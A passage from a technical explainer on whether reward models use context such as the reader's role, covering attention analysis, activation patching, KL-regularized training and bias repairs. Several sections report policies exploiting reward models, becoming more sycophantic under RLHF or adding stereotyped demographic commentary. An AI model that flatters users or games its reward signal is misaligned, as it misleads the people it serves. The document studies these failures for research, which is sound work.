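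The other version resembled a set of reversal items. For a random half of the original pairs, the researchers added a copy with the opposite label and an extra instruction in the prompt. The instruction was to keep the response as short as possible if the originally preferred response was the longer one, and to make it as long as possible otherwise. Ordinary training on this mixture gave a RewardBench average of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The prompt-free part had come to score the originally rejected responses higher. Giving priority to pairs with small prompt-free margins raised the average to 51.6%. Adding reversals to the training data may therefore not be enough, at least for a model this small, if the new labels follow a pattern that is easier to learn than the original preferences.

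Mao and colleagues mostly use prompts from unrelated examples to estimate the prompt-free part. A tester diagnosing a role failure should keep the request fixed and vary only the role. Otherwise, the result will mix the role's effect with that of the whole question. The split is also valid only if the two parts add together, which may not be true of every reward model. A prompt-free preference isn't always a fault, since a reward model should prefer a safe answer about a drug to a dangerous one for both the pharmacist and the patient.

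Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* by trying to recover the prompt from the response. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt, and treated a low error as a sign that the response addresses the prompt. The error was lower for original responses than for rewrites with a different style in 87.7% of cases, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses. The error can help to separate relevance from padding, but it would probably not help with the pharmacist and the patient, since both drug answers address the same question.

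### Mathematics problems without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer comparison between removing the context and replacing it. It studies reward models that estimate whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. The researchers then repeated the selection without the question in the reward model's input, and again with the solutions paired with questions from other problems.

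The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from eight.

| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1, scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
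| Llama 3.1, scoring each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the Llama model that scores whole solutions kept 7.4 of the 10.4 points it had gained from selection, but it lost the whole gain when given the wrong question. A model that ignored questions would have done equally well either way. These models can therefore rank solutions without the question, but they use it when they have it.

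Changing only the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it changed them more than removing the question or replacing it with another one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on whether the question and solution are consistent than on whether the reasoning solves the problem.

These results have limited relevance to roles. A written solution often repeats the numbers from the question and shows what has to be found, so it still contains much of the question's information after the question is removed. But neither drug answer reveals who asked. A correct proof is also correct for every reader, so these tests never require a model to reverse its ranking of two good answers.

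The sensitivity to numbers shows that a reward model can respond to a change of a few words. But a changed number contradicts the solution, and the model can detect this by comparing the two texts. Replacing "pharmacist" with "patient" contradicts nothing in either drug answer, so the model has to infer what each person needs. It could pass every test in mathematics without being able to do that. Deleting a role can also give very different results from replacing it, so a small effect from deletion doesn't show that a model ignores roles.

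### Whether attention weights are evidence

Dou and colleagues also measured their reward model's attention weights at the position that produces the score. They report that only a small share of the attention went to the context. Averaged over groups of layers, 60% to 89% went to two special markers, one before the context and one between the context and the response.

In their figures, the context received at least as much attention as the response in six of the seven groups of layers, so the figures don't show that the response received much more. Depending on the layers, the context received 5% to 22% in total and the response 6% to 20%. The context's share looks small in the published chart partly because the chart divides the context into five segments.

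They then compared attention on pairs that the model ranked correctly and incorrectly, using RMB, a separate benchmark for reward models. They conclude that the model attended more to the context when it was right, but they give no correlation coefficient. The published weights in each comparison add up to about 100% within the context, so they show how attention was distributed across the context but not how much the context received in total. For correctly ranked pairs, the first tenth of the context received 8% to 19% and the last tenth 12% to 20%. For incorrectly ranked pairs, the figures were 8% to 11% and 17% to 24%. Earlier text therefore received relatively more attention when the model was right. However, the two groups contain different conversations, and the easier ones may have had more relevant text near the start.

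Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the attention affected the score. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting the word, and that very different attention patterns could produce nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputes their conclusion and proposes other ways to test whether attention is informative. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is but isn't a reliable indicator.

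Information from the context can also reach the score indirectly, through the marker between the context and the response. The marker can collect information from the whole context, so some of the final position's attention to the marker may be indirect use of the context. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this kind of path in models that answer questions about images. Blocking the answer position from attending directly to a question placed just before it lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, partly because tokens in between still carried the question's content.

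An intervention changes something inside the model to test how the output changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four small language models paid to punctuation and words such as "of" by 16% to 24%. Earlier experiments in the study had suggested that these tokens help models keep track of context. The extra attention had no effect on two models, an average effect of about zero on the third, and a possibly harmful effect on the fourth. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, and they didn't test roles or reward models. But the result shows that increasing attention to useful text doesn't necessarily make a model use it better.

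Activation patching changes the network's internal states instead. The experimenter runs a model on two versions of an input, copies one component's internal state from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output (*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, 2026). If the output changes, that component's state has a causal effect on it.

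*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared patching with a measure of how much each component directly adds to a reward model's score. The two rankings of components should agree if direct contributions reveal what the score depends on, but their average rank correlation was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. In one example, the last layers made the largest direct contributions but had almost no effect when patched, while the first layers had the largest effects. Each correlation came from a single pair of responses, so the exact values are uncertain. The experiment did not examine attention weights, but it shows that a component's visible contribution can be a poor guide to its causal effect in reward models too.

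To apply patching to a role, the tester would keep the two answers fixed and copy internal states between the pharmacist's run and the patient's. Suppose the technical answer leads by 0.6 for the pharmacist and trails by 0.6 for the patient. If copying the states at the role words from the patient's run into the pharmacist's changes the pharmacist's margin from 0.6 to −0.4, those states account for 1.0 of the 1.2-point difference between the roles. Repeating this at later layers and positions would show where the role information goes.

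Patching is less useful when a model's margin is the same under both roles, because there is no difference to trace. The tester could instead train a probe, a small classifier, to identify the role from the model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the role information reached those states, so the template didn't delete it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, though. To test that, the tester still has to change the role and see whether the margin changes.

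## What a result means for a system trained on the scores

Suppose a reward model ranks the technical answer first for everyone, and a developer uses it to train a language model (the policy). Whether this harms patients depends on how the policy answered them before training and on how strongly training optimizes it for the reward model's scores.

### What training converges to

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy should maximize, for each prompt x,

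average score − β × average of log[π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)]

where π is the policy's probability of a response y and π_ref is the starting model's. Both averages run over the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The constant β, which also appears in the DPO formula, sets the price of drifting.

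At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Its worth on response y is r(x, y) − β × (log[π/π_ref] + 1). Setting this equal to one constant for all responses and solving for π gives

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) contains a short version of this derivation and shows that there is no other solution. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z(x):

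odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(M(x) / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) states the same result in logarithms. The multiplying factor depends only on the margin M(x) and β. If the margin is the same for the pharmacist and the patient, as in Model 1 of the three invented reward models, the factor is also the same, and any difference in how the trained policy treats them comes from the starting model.

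Dividing the pharmacist's odds by the patient's gives the effect on role-dependent behavior directly:

ratio of the two odds after training = ratio before training × exp(I / β)

Here I is the interaction contrast. A positive contrast makes the policy distinguish the roles more sharply than before, and a contrast of zero leaves the ratio unchanged.

### The pharmacist and the patient after training

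Suppose the starting policy gives only the two drug answers and already adapts to the reader. Its odds of giving the technical answer over the plain one are 4 to 1 for the pharmacist and 1 to 4 for the patient. If the reward model favors the technical answer by a margin of 0.6 for both readers and β = 0.2, training multiplies both odds by e^(0.6/0.2) = e³, or about 20. The odds become about 80 to 1 for the pharmacist and 5 to 1 for the patient, so the chance of getting the technical answer rises from 80% to 99% for the pharmacist and from 20% to 83% for the patient. The policy still adapts to the reader, since the pharmacist's odds are still 16 times the patient's, but it now usually gives the patient the wrong answer.

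The next table shows the chance of getting the technical answer for all three invented reward models at other values of β. All three have a margin of 0.6 for the pharmacist, but their margins for the patient are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.6.

| Use of the scores | Pharmacist, any model | Patient, Model 1 | Patient, Model 2 | Patient, Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
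| Training, β = 1 | 88% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Training, β = 0.2 | 99% | 83% | 29% | 1% |
| Training, β = 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| Best of 8 samples | over 99.9% | 83% | 83% | under 0.1% |

The starting model's habits largely survive a reward model that ignores roles if β is high, but disappear if β is low. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the starting odds against the higher-scoring answer. For Model 1 and the patient, this is 0.6 / ln 4, or about 0.43. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a difference of just 0.1 points would make the higher-scoring of two initially equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Real training stops long before it reaches such odds, but it moves the model toward them.

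Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. With Model 1 or Model 2, a patient gets the plain answer only if all eight samples are plain, which happens 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. Model 2's smaller margin for the patient limits the damage in training with β = 0.2, but it doesn't change which sample best-of-N selects.

GRPO's standardization also removes some of that protection. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, with very large groups and no limit on the size of an update, each round of GRPO has the same target formula, but with standardized scores instead of raw ones.

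The formula also treats each prompt separately, but one network answers them all, so what it learns from pharmacists' prompts may carry over to patients' prompts. A starting policy that rarely gives patients the technical answer offers some protection. If it gave that answer once in 1,000 times, training on Model 1's scores with β = 0.2 would raise the rate to about 2%.

### Do measured margins predict behavior?

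The best evidence that they do comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The context in this case is what the user believes, not the user's role. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, the study generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

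They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The sign of the average margin, measured on one model's responses, therefore predicted whether selection would make another model more or less sycophantic. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point, though that comparison pooled all the prompts.

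### When training adds a difference that doesn't belong

A reward model can also teach a policy to respond to a detail it should ignore. Demir and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model gave responses a small bonus when they were scored under their own prompt, and then trained policies with that model. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, where swapping race or gender should not affect the answer.

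Three language models rated full answers to held-out prompts on whether the substance, tone and assumptions about the person's ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unrequested remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO raised the reward but lowered all four ratings. When asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, one trained policy gave general advice, but for a black grandmother it called for "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator."

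The reward model's scores show the same separation. The researchers scored responses written for one group under the other group's prompt, swapping words such as "he" and "she" where needed. Before training, these responses scored almost the same as the ones written for that prompt. After ordinary GRPO, they scored lower than the ones written for that prompt, so the policy had learned group-specific answers that the reward model scored highly only for the matching group.

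The judges' individual ratings are noisy. On invariant pairs, all three gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only fair because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Comparisons between methods average over many pairs, which reduces the noise.

### Repairs that compare the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested several ways of changing the training signal. The simplest, reward symmetrization, gives each response the average of its scores under both prompts, after swapping any demographic words. A response that scores well only under its own prompt therefore gets a lower reward. But averaging doesn't penalize the gap between the two scores, so a response with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one with two scores of 5. Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the policy began adding paragraphs of demographic commentary.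 The researchers suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

Reward expectation matching instead adjusts each response's reward to bring the average scores for the two prompts together. Its basic version compares scores across prompts, so a prompt offset can look like a difference in quality. The transformed version scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, so the offset cancels. The judges rated this version highest, and its reward on ordinary held-out prompts was close to that of unmodified GRPO.

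All of these methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it. In further runs, the researchers also trained on dependent pairs, where the answer should use race or gender, and applied the correction only to invariant pairs. The judges' ratings of dependent answers then stayed near their starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary GRPO. But the policy trained with transformed matching did worse on multiple-choice questions that call for treating groups differently. On a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups ended as large as under ordinary GRPO.

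These corrections would be harmful on a reversal item. Averaging Model 3's margins of 0.6 for the pharmacist and −0.6 for the patient gives zero, which erases the behavior the developer wants.

Shapira and colleagues mathematically derive a narrower correction, the smallest change to the policy that stops training from making an unwanted behavior more common. In the drug example, it subtracts 0.6 from the technical answer's score whenever a patient asks, which holds the odds at 1 to 4. Correct margins would do better, since Model 3 with β = 0.2 lowers the odds to about 1 to 80. The correction also needs a reliable detector of technical answers, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not train a policy with the correction.

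### Training the reward model to attend to context

Dou and colleagues tried to repair the reward model itself. Their method, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual training loss. One rewards attention from the scoring position to relevant parts of the context, which GPT-4o identifies beforehand. The other discourages uneven attention, because a model could otherwise satisfy the first term by concentrating its attention on a few words that help only on the training set.

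One policy was trained with AttnRM and another with a standard reward model, both from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers to 100 randomly chosen test prompts.

| Task | AttnRM's policy wins | Tie | AttnRM's policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summarization | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The result for summarization is convincing if each row covers 100 prompts. The other two results are weaker, since two equally good policies would produce a split as uneven as 36 to 20 about 4% of the time. Summaries depend heavily on the text in the context, so a larger gain on summarization fits the idea behind the method. On preference data from other sources, AttnRM's average accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 58.8% for the standard model.

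Both added terms seem to help. With ties excluded, the full method won 63.8% of comparisons on familiar kinds of prompts. It won 56.1% without the term for even attention and 54.7% without the term for stronger attention. But these comparisons measure general quality with one context per prompt. A policy could win them without treating a pharmacist and a patient differently, so a developer who adopts AttnRM to fix a role failure still needs to rerun the context-swap test.

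### Retesting after a repair

Suppose a developer fixes the drug item by adding training pairs in which pharmacists get technical answers and patients get plain ones. The reward model may learn what each reader needs, or it may only learn to link the word "pharmacist" with technical prose. Scores on the original items won't show which it learned. Even the wording "a pharmacist, not a patient," which puts both words in both contexts, doesn't rule out a shortcut after such training, because the model can learn to match the answer's style to whichever role comes first.

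The retest therefore needs contexts in which the familiar words are missing or point the wrong way:

| What changes | New context for the drug question | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| The role has no name | "The user checks prescriptions in a hospital dispensary." | Technical |
| The other role's name appears | "The user is a patient whose sister is a pharmacist." | Plain |
| The reader is someone else | "The user is a pharmacist writing a note for a patient." | Plain |
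| The role is new | "The user is a hospital doctor." | Technical |

Suppose the repaired model's joint accuracy rises from 55% to 90% on the original items and reaches 85% on new requests with the old role descriptions, but only 40% on items built from contexts like these. The model has probably learned the role descriptions rather than the readers' needs. The tester should also score the old model on this last set of items, since they may be harder.

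New items also have to be independent of the training data. Demir and colleagues divided their prompts into four parts, keeping both versions of a pair and everything else derived from the same conversation in the same part. They trained each policy on three parts and tested it on the fourth. Someone testing role use can go further and keep some roles out of training entirely.

Invariance items show whether the repair made the reward model too sensitive to roles. After training on many reversals, it might score a technical pancake recipe higher for a pharmacist. The retest should also include ordinary comparisons that mention no role. CARM's training hardly changed its accuracy on such comparisons, so a large fall would suggest that the repair was needlessly crude. Demir and colleagues similarly tracked ordinary quality with 725 prompts that had no human subject.

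The policy needs a separate test that uses full answers. One method that Demir and colleagues tried made the policy's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts. The resulting policy did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where it inserted short demographic phrases. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for bias, even a policy trained with ordinary GRPO looked unbiased. To test how the policy handles roles, blind judges could read its complete answers to pharmacists and to patients.

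Before starting a training run, a developer can try best-of-N sampling with the starting policy. If the share of plain answers to patients falls as N grows, the reward model is still scoring those answers too low.

### A pass on fixed answers

A reward model can pass the test without teaching the policy to use roles. One reason is that its margins may be too small. A reward model with margins of 0.02 for the pharmacist and −0.02 for the patient gets the reversal item right, but with β = 0.2 it changes each person's odds by only about 10%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested an extreme case by taking the reward that defined quality in its experiment and squeezing the scores together without changing any ranking. The resulting reward was still perfectly accurate, but it trained a worse policy than some less accurate reward models did.

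A policy also writes answers that the tester never scored. For example, no test item contained the kind of demographic commentary that appeared under reward symmetrization. The longer training continues, the more chances the policy has to find text that scores highly for the wrong reason.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a case where the outcome depended on when training stopped. It compared policies trained with two versions of a judge that reasons before scoring, one trained for judging and one off the shelf. The policy trained with the first judge reached a peak quality rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. In a separate experiment, the judge that was most accurate on fixed comparisons did not produce the best policy. A developer who wants to know how a system treats patients therefore has to test the version that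 patients will use.
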